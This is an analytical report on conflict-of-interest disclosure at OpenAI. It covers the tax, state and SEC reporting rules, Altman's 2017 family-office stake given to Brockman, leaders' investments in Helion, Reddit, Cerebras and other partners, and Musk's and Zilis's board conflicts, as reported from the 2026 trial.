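The registry asks about those interests in a yearly renewal report, due four and a half months after the charity's financial year ends. The charity must disclose any contract, loan, lease or other financial transaction with a director or officer, or with an entity in which one of them had a financial interest. There is no minimum amount. A charity that buys from a firm in which a director owns 2% must report the purchase to California, even though it can leave the purchase off Schedule L.

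All but very small charities must also send California a copy of their federal return. A charity that does not file can lose its good standing, and with it the right to operate or raise money in the state. The question about transactions covers only the charity's own dealings, so it generally excludes deals between OpenAI's business and leaders' firms.

Audited accounts can provide another check, because US accounting standards require them to disclose material related-party transactions. California requires charities with annual revenue of at least $2 million to have their accounts audited and make them publicly available. OpenAI's nonprofit had far less revenue than that in 2024. OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's financial statements, but no one had audited them, either separately or as part of a group.

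OpenAI's 2024 return lists Delaware as the only other state that must receive a copy. Delaware also requires each corporation to file an annual report that includes its directors but not their investments.

### Investors in the business

While OpenAI's business remains private, investors receive the information they negotiate for. Securities law forbids false statements and misleading half-truths in private share sales, but it does not make private companies list their dealings with insiders.

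A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to describe any transaction that meets three conditions:

- The company took part in it, or plans to.
- The amount involved exceeds $120,000.
- A "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest in it.

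Related persons include directors, board candidates, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the company's voting shares, and close relatives of any of these people. The company must name the related person and give the approximate value of the deal and of that person's interest in it. It must also describe its procedure for approving such deals and identify any recent ones that did not go through it.

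Item 404's $120,000 threshold applies to the value of the whole deal, not to the insider's profit. But the rule generally treats an interest as immaterial if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, or from related persons' combined stake of less than 10% in that company. If OpenAI paid a supplier $1 billion and the only connection was a director's 6% stake in the supplier, OpenAI would generally not have to disclose the deal.

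The OpenAI Foundation would be a related person of OpenAI Group because it holds far more than 5% of the shares, so the Group would have to disclose significant deals with the Foundation. The registration statement would also show the shareholdings of directors and top executives, and the pay they received from anyone for work at the company. If the statement omitted required information that was material, people who bought the shares could sue the company, its directors and the officers who signed the statement.

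On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) identified the document as an S-1. OpenAI had not decided when to go public and said "it may be a while". The announcement did not reveal what the draft contained about the leaders' interests.

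SEC staff review a confidential draft of the registration statement and send comments, and the company revises it. The company must publish the statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to large investors. If it abandons the offering before publishing the drafts, they may never become public.

Even a published S-1 would reveal little about OpenAI's early years. In a registration statement, Item 404 covers the three most recent completed financial years and the current one, so a filing in 2026 would go back to the start of 2023. OpenAI would not have to describe a deal from 2017 unless it continued into that period.

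### Arrangements that no public filing covers

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical arrangements. The entries in the last column hold if OpenAI Group has published a registration statement and the arrangement falls within the years the statement covers.

| Arrangement | Form 990 | California renewal report | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director sells the charity $200,000 of equipment | Yes | Yes | No, unless the business takes part |
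| A leader owns 20% of a firm that supplies the business | No | No | Yes, if the deal exceeds $120,000 and the interest is material |
| A leader owns 5% of that firm and has no other role in it | No | No | Generally no |
| A leader gives a colleague a stake in a private investment | Possibly, as a business relationship or outside pay | No | Generally no, unless it is pay for work at the company |

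The leader's 5% stake in the supplier might not appear in any public filing. If the supplier were worth $10 billion, the stake would be worth $500 million, and a large contract with OpenAI could raise its value considerably. Only the organisation's conflict policy would require the leader to disclose the stake.

The gap has mattered more since 2019, because the for-profit business makes most of OpenAI's deals but only the charity files Form 990. Unless the business goes public, it has no equivalent duty to publish its dealings with leaders' firms.

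### What a donor can find out

Donors have no general right to information about the finances of a charity's leaders. Like anyone else, they can read Form 990 and the state filings, but the right to inspect OpenAI's books belonged to its directors. Musk therefore had that right only until he left the board, although he remained a donor until 2020. Civic Intelligence's copy of the 2018 return dates his departure to 21 February of that year.

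A large donor can bargain for a gift agreement that requires the charity to report conflicts of interest, or to return the money if it breaks the terms. Without an agreement, the donor's main protection is the law against fraud. A charity may not lie or tell misleading half-truths to obtain a gift, but it generally does not commit fraud by keeping quiet about its leaders' investments unless it has a duty to disclose them. A donor who asks about those investments before giving and receives a false answer has a much stronger claim than one who never asked.

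## The 2017 stake in Altman's family office

In 2017 Sam Altman gave Greg Brockman a share of his family office, the private entity that holds and manages Altman's investments. The share was worth $10 million at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), and Brockman told the court in May 2026 that he still held a percentage of the fund. When Altman gave him the share, Altman was a director of the nonprofit and Brockman was its chief technology officer. The share was worth nearly a third of the nonprofit's total donations that year.

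### A substitute for Y Combinator stock

Brockman explained the grant by telling Musk, "We ran out of YC stock fulfilling others' offers", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. YC is Y Combinator, a start-up incubator Altman ran when he co-founded OpenAI.

The founders had discussed paying staff partly in outside stock since June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email in which Altman proposed giving researchers a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator. He wrote that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". Musk replied, "Agree on all." A nonprofit has no shares to offer. This plan would have let researchers profit from equity without giving them a reason to commercialise their work.

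Musk was less sure by November. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he objected that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". But in another email that month, he suggested that employees could convert cash pay into stock in YC or his rocket company, SpaceX.

Because the family office was Altman's own, the value of Brockman's share would rise and fall with Altman's personal fortune. Y Combinator, by contrast, has other owners, and the value of its stock depends on many start-ups.

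Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, described the stake in an email as "percentage ownership". An automated summary of a Verge story, *OpenAI’s president does “all the things,” except answer a question*, puts it at 1%, which would have made the whole office worth about $1 billion in 2017. The trial coverage doesn't show whether Altman could buy the stake back, whether Brockman would have lost it by leaving OpenAI, or what it was worth after 2017.

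The timing is also unclear. Khaleej Times dates the grant to 2017 without giving a month, while WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that Brockman was "initially paid" with the stake. Brockman had worked at OpenAI since its launch in December 2015, so Altman may have promised him something well before granting the stake.

Brockman was not the only recipient. Bloomberg Government reported that Altman testified he contributed $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. The $3.75 million matches his 2016 loan to the charity, which supports the inference from the tax return that he forgave the loan. It is unclear how much the other employees received, because the "multiple" may include Brockman's $10 million, which was already more than two and a half times $3.75 million.

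### How Musk found out

Altman mentioned the arrangement to Birchall in conversation. Birchall then emailed Musk that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" with part of his family office and warned that "Greg is going to have a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the grant a "side deal" that Musk had not been told about. Lopatto found that part of the argument unconvincing because the emails plainly showed that Altman himself had told Birchall. She still thought the conflict of interest was the most damaging information Musk's team had produced by then. Brockman testified that Musk did not learn of the stake immediately, but that he and Altman disclosed it in 2017 when Musk asked.

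These accounts differ less than they seem to, since all of them allow that Altman made the grant without telling Musk first. The emails show that Musk later found out, which by Brockman's dating was in 2017, while Musk was still a director. If the two question marks were how Musk "asked", Brockman is a little generous to himself, because Musk had already heard the news from Birchall. With respect to Musk, "late disclosure" is a more accurate description than "concealment".

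The reported testimony does not establish whether Altman, Brockman or Musk told the rest of the board about the stake, in 2017 or later. Birchall worked for Musk, not OpenAI, and Musk was only one director. Musk had Birchall's warning in writing, so he could have raised the matter with the board himself.

His knowledge also made the stake a poor basis for a lawsuit filed in 2024, because he had only three years to bring his claims, according to Fortune (2026). Molo had used the stake to attack Brockman's independence, but the jury made no finding about it.

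### Which rules reach a private payment

The grant falls outside both states' statutes on conflicted deals and the federal tax on excess benefits because the money was Altman's, not the charity's. If Altman was supplementing a salary, the charity benefited financially.

Congress, too, has focused mainly on money flowing out of charities. Four days after Brockman first testified about the stake, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about an investigation into conflicts of interest. Its stated concern was that charitable funds might be diverted to raise the value of companies in which a charity's leaders hold an interest, whereas Altman's grant took nothing out of the charity.

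The general duty of loyalty is broader than these statutes. Under ordinary agency law, which applies to corporate officers, people who act for an organisation may not accept a material benefit from someone else in connection with that work unless the organisation knows the facts and consents. This rule applies even if the organisation loses no money. An executive who is also paid by someone else may favour that person's wishes, and the employer is entitled to decide whether to accept that risk. In Brockman's case, the natural body to consent was the board, acting without Altman. Musk could not have consented for the whole board, even if he had been happy with the arrangement.

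This rule applies only if the grant was connected with Brockman's work at OpenAI, and the evidence suggests that it was. Birchall used the word "compensated", and Brockman explained the stake as a replacement for stock that other recruits had received with their job offers. The same evidence suggests that the correct answer to the 2017 Form 990 question about outside pay was "yes", if the return's preparers knew of the grant. A 1% share alone would not have created a business relationship that the charity had to report, because the test for co-owners starts above 10%.

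Altman's position as the giver is easier to defend, because a director who spends his own money on a colleague's pay takes nothing from the charity. He would breach his duty if he received something improper in return, such as a promise to vote for him as chief executive. Musk's team argued that financial incentives had led Brockman to support Altman, which is a weaker allegation than a bargain over votes.

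While Brockman was a director, the grant could also have disqualified him from approving deals in which Altman had an interest, if it tied him closely enough to Altman. Delaware judges have considered long business relationships and shared family holidays when deciding whether a director was independent of another person. Ten million dollars from Altman would surely count, though how much would depend on Brockman's other wealth. He still lists an interest in Stripe, where he was an early executive.

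A stake in a family office also gives its owner an indirect interest in whatever the office holds. If Altman's office owned $200 million of a supplier's shares and Brockman owned 1% of the office, his share of that holding would be worth $2 million. If the board knew about Altman's interest but not about the 2017 grant, it would exclude Altman from a vote on the supplier and count Brockman as disinterested.

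### A salary subsidy or a purchase of loyalty

OpenAI did have trouble paying enough. Musk wrote in his draft of the launch announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In February 2016 Altman told him that the charity would need more money than planned, partly because of salaries in the field. Altman also gave equity to other employees, who presumably had much less influence over his position than Brockman did. If he had been secretly buying an ally against Musk, it would have been odd to tell the man who managed Musk's money.

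Brockman's conduct in September 2017 is further evidence against the idea that the stake bought his support. He and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had not "been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process". They asked him whether artificial general intelligence was his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who then worked for Musk, told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and planned to take ten days away from OpenAI to think about whether he wanted to work with them.

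The strength of that evidence depends on the month Brockman received the stake, which is unknown. If he already owned it in September, it had not secured his obedience. If Altman granted it later in the year, it could have been part of a reconciliation, although Brockman's explanation about YC stock suggests an older commitment.

The argument that Altman was buying Brockman's loyalty rests mostly on the form of the payment. Altman could have donated the money to OpenAI for salaries. The board would then have decided how much of it Brockman should receive, his pay would have appeared on OpenAI's tax return, and Brockman would have had no continuing stake in Altman's wealth. Altman may not have had $10 million in cash, since founders and investors often have most of their money in private companies, but he could have given Brockman shares in some of those companies outright.

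Altman reasoned in 2015 that outside stock would reduce conflicts because its value did not depend on what the researchers built. That reasoning counts against his choice of a share in his family office in 2017. The share's value did not depend much on OpenAI's research at the time, but it did depend on Altman.

Musk was making gifts at the same time. In July 2017 he offered Brockman, Sutskever and others Tesla Model 3 cars in appreciation of their work, and OpenAI later acknowledged four cars worth about $250,000 in total. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported that Brockman accepted a car but testified that he saw the offer as an attempt to influence him. Lopatto notes that both sides had agreed before trial that Musk donated the cars to OpenAI, but Musk testified that he gave them to the individuals personally. The distinction matters because a car given through the charity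 becomes part of the pay it provides, while a personal gift may not.

The family-office stake was worth about 160 times as much as one of the cars, which were worth about $62,500 each. If Brockman thought a car might be meant to influence him, Birchall's worry about the stake should not have surprised him.

On balance, a salary subsidy is the better explanation of why Altman made the grant. There is little direct evidence that he meant to buy loyalty. Birchall, who predicted that the grant would affect Brockman, worked for Altman's rival in a struggle over control. But a payment can create a conflict of interest even if the payer has no bad motive. A board could have fully accepted the explanation about YC stock and still concluded that Brockman should not help decide Altman's future. Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that," when Molo pressed him at the trial on whether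 he was loyal to Altman.

### What the board needed to know

Birchall's email told Musk that the stake existed, and that it was compensation. To judge how far it might influence Brockman, the directors would have needed to know:

- the percentage, the estimated value and how Altman had arrived at it
- the date of the grant and of any earlier promise
- whether it was pay for work at OpenAI, and whether Brockman would keep it if he left
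- whether Altman could cancel it, dilute it or buy it back, and on what terms
- which of the office's holdings did business with OpenAI or might do so
- which other employees had received equity from Altman

Whether Altman could cancel the stake matters most for loyalty. If he could, Brockman could have lost $10 million by opposing him. If Brockman owned the stake outright, he would still have had an interest in Altman's success as an investor, but Altman could not have punished him by taking it away.

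The directors could then have asked Brockman to withdraw from decisions about Altman's pay, appointment or dismissal. They could also have asked Altman to replace the share with cash or with stock he did not control. Either man would have had to update the disclosure as the office made new investments.

In September 2017, the founders showed that they knew how to bring up such an arrangement in advance. While they were discussing how much each might invest in a for-profit company, Brockman suggested that Sutskever could invest more than $2.5 million by borrowing from Altman, Brockman or both, with Sutskever's stock as collateral. The loan would have put one leader in debt to another, but Brockman proposed it in an email to Musk, Altman and Sutskever before anyone had lent any money.

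### The decisions it could have affected

The negotiations over a for-profit company lasted about six weeks in August and September 2017, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman first discussed an equal split among the four founders, which Musk rejected. Brockman and Sutskever later proposed giving Musk 51.20% and the other three 11.01% each. The family-office stake would hardly have affected Brockman's view of that division, because even if Altman had put his whole allocation into the office, a 1% share of the office would have given Brockman only 0.11% of the company on top of the 11.01% he would have owned directly.

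Brockman's stake was more sensitive in decisions about control. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, and Brockman was helping to choose between them while he held, or was about to receive, a stake in Altman's family office. The stake could also have affected votes on the proposed company's board. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Altman and Brockman. If Brockman could be relied on to vote with Altman, Musk would have needed Sutskever's support to win a contested vote. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, enough to outvote the other three founders.

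Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also discussed removing Musk from the nonprofit's board. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against it because it felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission. Brockman's stake evidently didn't determine the decision, but Sutskever would have had good reason to want to know about it while they were deciding.

The stake probably mattered less to Brockman by November 2023 than it had in 2017, when OpenAI had no shares to give him. He now held a large interest in OpenAI's business, and Altman's dismissal threatened the value of that too. Brockman's vote could not have saved Altman, because the other four members of the six-person board all voted for the dismissal. If they had known about the stake, they would have had a further reason to deliberate without Brockman and to discount his support for Altman afterwards. But nearly all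 of OpenAI's employees also wanted Altman back, so the stake isn't needed to explain Brockman's support.

The grant could have mattered more to how the directors judged Altman's candour. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. A $10 million payment to a fellow director would have been relevant to the same concern. The trial coverage doesn't establish whether Toner and her colleagues knew about the payment when they voted.

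As OpenAI's president, Brockman can still influence its dealings with companies in which Altman's family office has invested.

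## Outside investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman and Brockman have also invested in companies that sell to OpenAI, work with it or have discussed being bought by it. A deal with OpenAI can raise the value of those investments, which gives both men a reason to favour the other company over OpenAI.

Suppose a leader owns 20% of a supplier that investors value at $1 billion, so the stake is worth $200 million. OpenAI signs a large contract with the supplier, and investors raise its value to $1.5 billion. The leader has gained $100 million on paper, even if OpenAI paid a fair price for something it needed.

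If OpenAI overpaid the supplier by $50 million, the supplier's owners would keep the excess, and the leader's share would be $10 million. The leader would lose only about $500,000 on a 1% stake in OpenAI, or nothing without shares in OpenAI.

If the outside company is a customer of OpenAI, its owners want OpenAI to charge it too little. If OpenAI is thinking of buying the company, the owners want OpenAI to pay too much.

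A leader can benefit from shares that have risen in value without selling them, because lenders will generally lend more against them. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line and used the money for further investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

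### What Altman and Brockman own

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. His stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The week before, Brockman had testified that he had invested in several of OpenAI's major partners, including Cerebras, CoreWeave and Helion, WIRED reported.

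The table covers the most important cases.

| Company | Leader's interest | Dealings with OpenAI | Disclosure and recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, fusion power | Altman owns about a third; Brockman has a stake | Power agreements in 2024 and 2026; a rejected $500 million investment | Altman pitched the company to the board and says he was recused from final decisions |
| Reddit, social media | Altman held over $600 million in 2024 and sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in 2024 | Securities filings showed the stake; Altman helped negotiate and says the board kept final approval |
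| Cerebras, AI chips | Altman had $3.2 million at the end of 2025; Brockman had about 78,000 shares | Takeover talks; a later contract worth over $20 billion | Neither man reportedly told Musk in 2017; Altman claims recusal only in general terms |
| Stripe, payments | Altman had $633 million at the end of 2025; Brockman has an interest | Commercial deal | Altman claims recusal only in general terms |
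| CoreWeave, computing power | Brockman has invested | Major partnership | Not known |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | Altman had $258 million at the end of 2025 | Partnership | Altman claims recusal only in general terms |
| Stoke Space, rockets | Altman's family office has invested | Talks about a takeover or controlling stake, no longer active | Not known |

Altman said at the trial that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. He gave more detail about Helion and Reddit.

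### Cerebras

Altman and Brockman both invested in the AI chipmaker Cerebras in 2017, the year they were pushing for a deal between it and OpenAI, according to Glitchwire, a small news site. Khaleej Times reported that Brockman testified he held shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. Glitchwire also reports that neither man disclosed his stake to Musk, then a fellow director. When Molo asked Brockman about the overlap, he said it "wasn't something on my mind".

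OpenAI never bought Cerebras, so neither man profited from a takeover. But they had a clear conflict of interest during the talks. OpenAI was still a nonprofit without shares, so they owned part of the possible seller and none of the buyer. A higher price would have benefited them and cost the charity money. They should have disclosed their stakes to the whole board before it discussed a purchase, even if those stakes were small.

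Eight years later OpenAI became one of Cerebras's most important customers. Cerebras set out the terms in the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering. Under a contract signed in December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in cash or in computing power. The interest rate is 6%, according to Claw Times.

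In return, OpenAI received a warrant, a right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a fixed price of a thousandth of a cent each. At the offering price of $185, they would be worth about $6.2 billion, although OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys 2,000 megawatts in total. Cerebras also agreed not to sell certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors.

These terms suggest that OpenAI bargained hard, but proving that it chose the best supplier would require comparing them with other chipmakers' offers.

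The contract also benefited existing shareholders. Cerebras sold shares to private investors for about $36 each in autumn 2025 and for $89 in early 2026, after signing with OpenAI. At the May offering price, Brockman's 78,000 shares were worth $14.4 million, compared with about $2.8 million the previous autumn. Altman's stake grew more than sixfold between December and late June, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of another Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's contract cannot explain the whole rise, because Cerebras also signed a deal with Amazon's cloud business in March and demand for AI chips was strong.

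By 2025, however, Brockman had little reason to want OpenAI to overpay Cerebras. He owned about 0.04% of Cerebras and roughly 3.5% of OpenAI, assuming his OpenAI stake was worth $30 billion and the whole company $850 billion. If OpenAI had overpaid by $1 billion, he would have gained about $400,000 through Cerebras and lost about $35 million through OpenAI. Altman had no direct OpenAI shares to offset his interest in Cerebras, but that interest was a very small part of his fortune.

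Brockman's interest was therefore a more serious conflict in 2017 than in 2025, although his Cerebras shares were worth far more in 2025. He still had to disclose them, because his colleagues could not have done this calculation without knowing what he owned.

Investors could not rely on finding these holdings in Cerebras's prospectus, because Altman and Brockman ran its customer, OpenAI, rather than Cerebras itself, and owned too little Cerebras stock to qualify as related persons.

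### Helion

Helion hopes to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, though no company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power. Altman first invested and became chairman in 2015. In 2021 he provided $375 million of a $500 million funding round. He owned about a third of the company at the end of 2025, a stake worth around $1.65 billion, according to GeekWire.

OpenAI has an ordinary business reason to talk to Helion, because OpenAI's data centres need huge amounts of electricity. But while Altman was Helion's chairman, he was also leading OpenAI's search for energy. He testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing resources.

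In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman testified that he had not signed it himself and had been "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what the recusal had covered, Altman answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

This narrow recusal left Altman free to propose and recommend the deal, and he did both. In his favour, the directors who heard his pitch in 2022 knew that he had started the discussions, which is one of the facts Delaware law requires a board to know. But most of those directors had left by 2024, so the new board would have needed the same information before it approved anything.

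The 2024 agreement was non-binding, according to Wallstreetcn. Altman said that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to do so later. OpenAI therefore risked little money, at least at first.

Altman later suggested a much riskier deal. Business Today reports that he proposed OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a Helion funding round expected to reach $1 billion. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion, and made Altman's third of the company worth more than $11 billion.

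Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough. OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology was viable. Some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. Altman was formally recused from the decision, but employees knew what their chief executive wanted.

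OpenAI declined to invest. This is the best evidence that its safeguards worked, since Altman wanted the investment and had a great deal to gain from it.

In June 2026, other investors put $465 million into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). At that valuation, the stake OpenAI would have bought for $500 million was worth about $220 million. The comparison is inexact, because investors might have paid more if OpenAI had been a shareholder. But the proposal would have been expensive for OpenAI and would have raised the value of Altman's existing shares.

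Under another agreement, OpenAI obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This may be the second agreement, from March 2026, which Altman said he knew of but not in detail. Helion has mentioned OpenAI's contract to prospective investors, so the contract could raise the value of Altman's stake even if OpenAI never uses any of Helion's power. To judge whether the contract was fair, a director would need to know the price of the power and what OpenAI would owe if it bought none.

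Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. Helion told GeekWire that he stepped down so the companies could explore future partnerships, and repeated his statement that he had recused himself from a potential deal. His departure ended his duties as a Helion director, which could have conflicted with his duties to OpenAI, but it did not change his shareholding, which Wallstreetcn valued at $4.1 billion or more after the June funding round.

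Other companies and investors have also taken Helion seriously. Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor signed agreements with it in 2023, and the US government planned to invest $175 million in October 2026, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026). A power agreement with Helion is therefore not obviously a favour to Altman, although some of this support is less independent than it looks. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Thrive Capital, which led the June round, has invested in OpenAI and is close to Altman. Altman had also asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

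*Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty over fusion startup’s Microsoft* (Stiffler, 2026) reported doubts about Helion's schedule for supplying Microsoft with power from 2028.

To go public, OpenAI would probably have to describe its Helion agreements in a published registration statement, because Altman's stake in Helion is far above the SEC's 10% threshold. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public before 2027, according to SmartAsset.

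### Reddit

Altman owned Reddit shares worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, according to Reuters. That May, OpenAI agreed to a $200 million deal for Reddit's data, which AI companies use to train and improve their models.

Altman took part in negotiating the deal. According to GeekWire, he testified that it grew out of mediation after a threat to sue, and that the directors wanted him involved because he knew the background best. "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," he said, adding that he had other people in the room. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

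A recusal in the usual sense would have kept Altman out of the negotiations as well as the vote. A negotiator can influence a deal long before the board sees it, by deciding what to ask for and when to stop. If the deal raised Reddit's share price by 10%, Altman would gain $60 million, nearly a third of what OpenAI had agreed to pay.

The arrangement could still have satisfied Delaware's conflict rules, which allow an interested person to negotiate if informed, disinterested directors approve the result. The board should have known about Altman's stake, because Reddit's securities filings disclosed it. If the directors did ask him to take part, they also knew his role.

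The board gave up an independent negotiator. Altman's knowledge of Reddit may have justified that choice, particularly if a lawsuit was likely. But the directors could still have used his knowledge by having him brief another negotiator, who would lead the talks.

### Stripe, CoreWeave and smaller holdings

Altman's stake in Stripe was his second largest on the list shown in court, and Brockman also has an interest in the company. Stripe processes payments for many businesses, so a deal with OpenAI is unlikely to change its value as much as a power contract could change Helion's. But two of OpenAI's most powerful leaders would still have had a financial reason to favor Stripe if the two companies had disagreed about fees.

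CoreWeave rents out computing power, one of OpenAI's largest costs. Brockman testified that he had invested in CoreWeave, but his conflict of interest is hard to assess without knowing the size and date of the investment. A stake bought after OpenAI had announced its contracts with CoreWeave would matter less than one he held while OpenAI was choosing a supplier.

OpenAI began working with Retro Biosciences soon after Altman invested in the company, according to Wallstreetcn. This raises a problem because a partner can benefit from OpenAI's reputation as well as its money. Working with a leading AI lab can help a young drug company raise money at a higher valuation, regardless of what either side pays.

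The other companies on the list were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, a device maker; Formation Bio, a drug developer; and Software Applications, an AI software company. When OpenAI bought Software Applications in October 2025, it disclosed that a fund associated with Altman held a passive investment in the company. It also said that two independent board committees had approved the purchase, so outsiders could learn about both the investment and the approval without a lawsuit.

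In summer 2025, Altman approached the rocket company Stoke Space and proposed that OpenAI acquire it or take a controlling stake, partly to build data centres in space. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. Business Today reports that this connection had not been reported before, and that after journalists asked about the talks, people close to OpenAI described them as no longer active.

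If Hydrazine is the family office in which Brockman received his share in 2017, he also had a small indirect interest in Stoke. A director who asked only for a list of Brockman's direct investments would have missed it.

A leader can have divided loyalties without owning shares. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a company Altman helped found to develop links between brains and computers. Altman holds no equity in Merge Labs, but he sits on its board, so he owes duties to the company while also running one of its investors.

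### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman also legally owned a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name. The OpenAI Startup Fund, launched in 2021, invests in young AI companies such as Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers. OpenAI marketed it as something like a corporate venture arm. But Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that Altman raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions. The fund had $175 million from partners such as Microsoft and nothing from OpenAI, NDTV reported.

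OpenAI said Altman's legal control was a temporary way to get the fund running quickly, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. OpenAI also said the structure had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", Quartz reported.

The general partner who runs a venture fund usually takes a share of its profits, often 20%. The Startup Fund's gross assets had grown to more than $325 million. A 20% share of a $150 million gain would have been worth $30 million. If OpenAI's second statement is accurate, Altman was not entitled to any such share.

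Altman had control of OpenAI's own venture fund. The general partner decides which startups receive money, and some of the fund's companies build products on OpenAI's models. Control normally belongs to the legal owner, whatever that person's job, and Altman remained the fund's legal owner when the board dismissed him in November 2023.

The temporary arrangement lasted more than two years. A securities filing of 29 March 2024 showed that Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, had taken control. OpenAI said the change provided "further clarity".

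Helen Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI responded to her broader criticisms by pointing to an independent review of his dismissal. The review had concluded that the directors did not dismiss him out of concern about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. That finding does not show whether he had told them about the fund. Even if he had no money in it, the directors needed to know who controlled a fund that used OpenAI's name.

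### Musk, Tesla and Shivon Zilis

Musk also had a conflict of interest while he was a director of OpenAI, because he ran Tesla. In June 2017 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, left to lead Tesla's work on AI for self-driving cars. OpenAI announced eight months later that Musk was leaving its board to avoid a future conflict, but Karpathy's move shows that Tesla and OpenAI were already competing for the same people.

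The general duty of loyalty covers hiring of this kind, but the conflict statutes do not, because the charity makes no deal. A director learns which employees are most valuable and which are unhappy, and he should not use that information to recruit them for his own company. Researchers are free to change jobs, and Karpathy may have wanted to leave anyway, but Musk should at least have told the other directors before Tesla made an offer. It is unclear whether he did.

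Tesla's offer was in one respect worse for OpenAI than Altman's gift to Brockman that year, because the charity lost an important employee to Tesla, while Altman's gift helped it keep one.

In early 2018, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Like Altman, who later proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion, he had a large stake in the company involved. His role at Tesla was well known, so disclosure was not the problem. The other founders rejected the merger, and OpenAI later declined to invest in Helion.

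After Musk left, he kept a close connection to the board through Shivon Zilis, who was a director from 2020 to 2023 while also working as his senior adviser. They have four children. According to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, Zilis was in effect a go-between for Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew that she and Musk were in regular contact.

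Zilis had twins in 2021 and did not tell the other directors that Musk was their father. Court records made this public in July 2022, so the directors could have known by then at the latest. Zilis stayed on the board until 2023.

OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that Zilis had continued to serve Musk's interests from inside the company, including by helping with plans to recruit its employees for his AI venture. California Insider reported that she answered "Certainly not" when they asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job while she was on the board.

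She voted to approve OpenAI's most important deal of that period, the 2023 contract in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to OpenAI's technology. Musk later argued that this contract was a key part of the breach of charitable trust, according to Local News Matters. Her vote counts against the idea that she simply did what Musk wanted.

Zilis's relationship with Musk probably did not disqualify her from that vote, because he had no financial interest in Microsoft's deal comparable to Altman's interest in Helion's. The greater risk was that confidential information would reach a future competitor. Her colleagues could have limited that risk by withholding sensitive papers or asking her to leave some discussions, but before July 2022 they did not know that she and Musk had children together.

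## What OpenAI's board knew, and the rules it adopted

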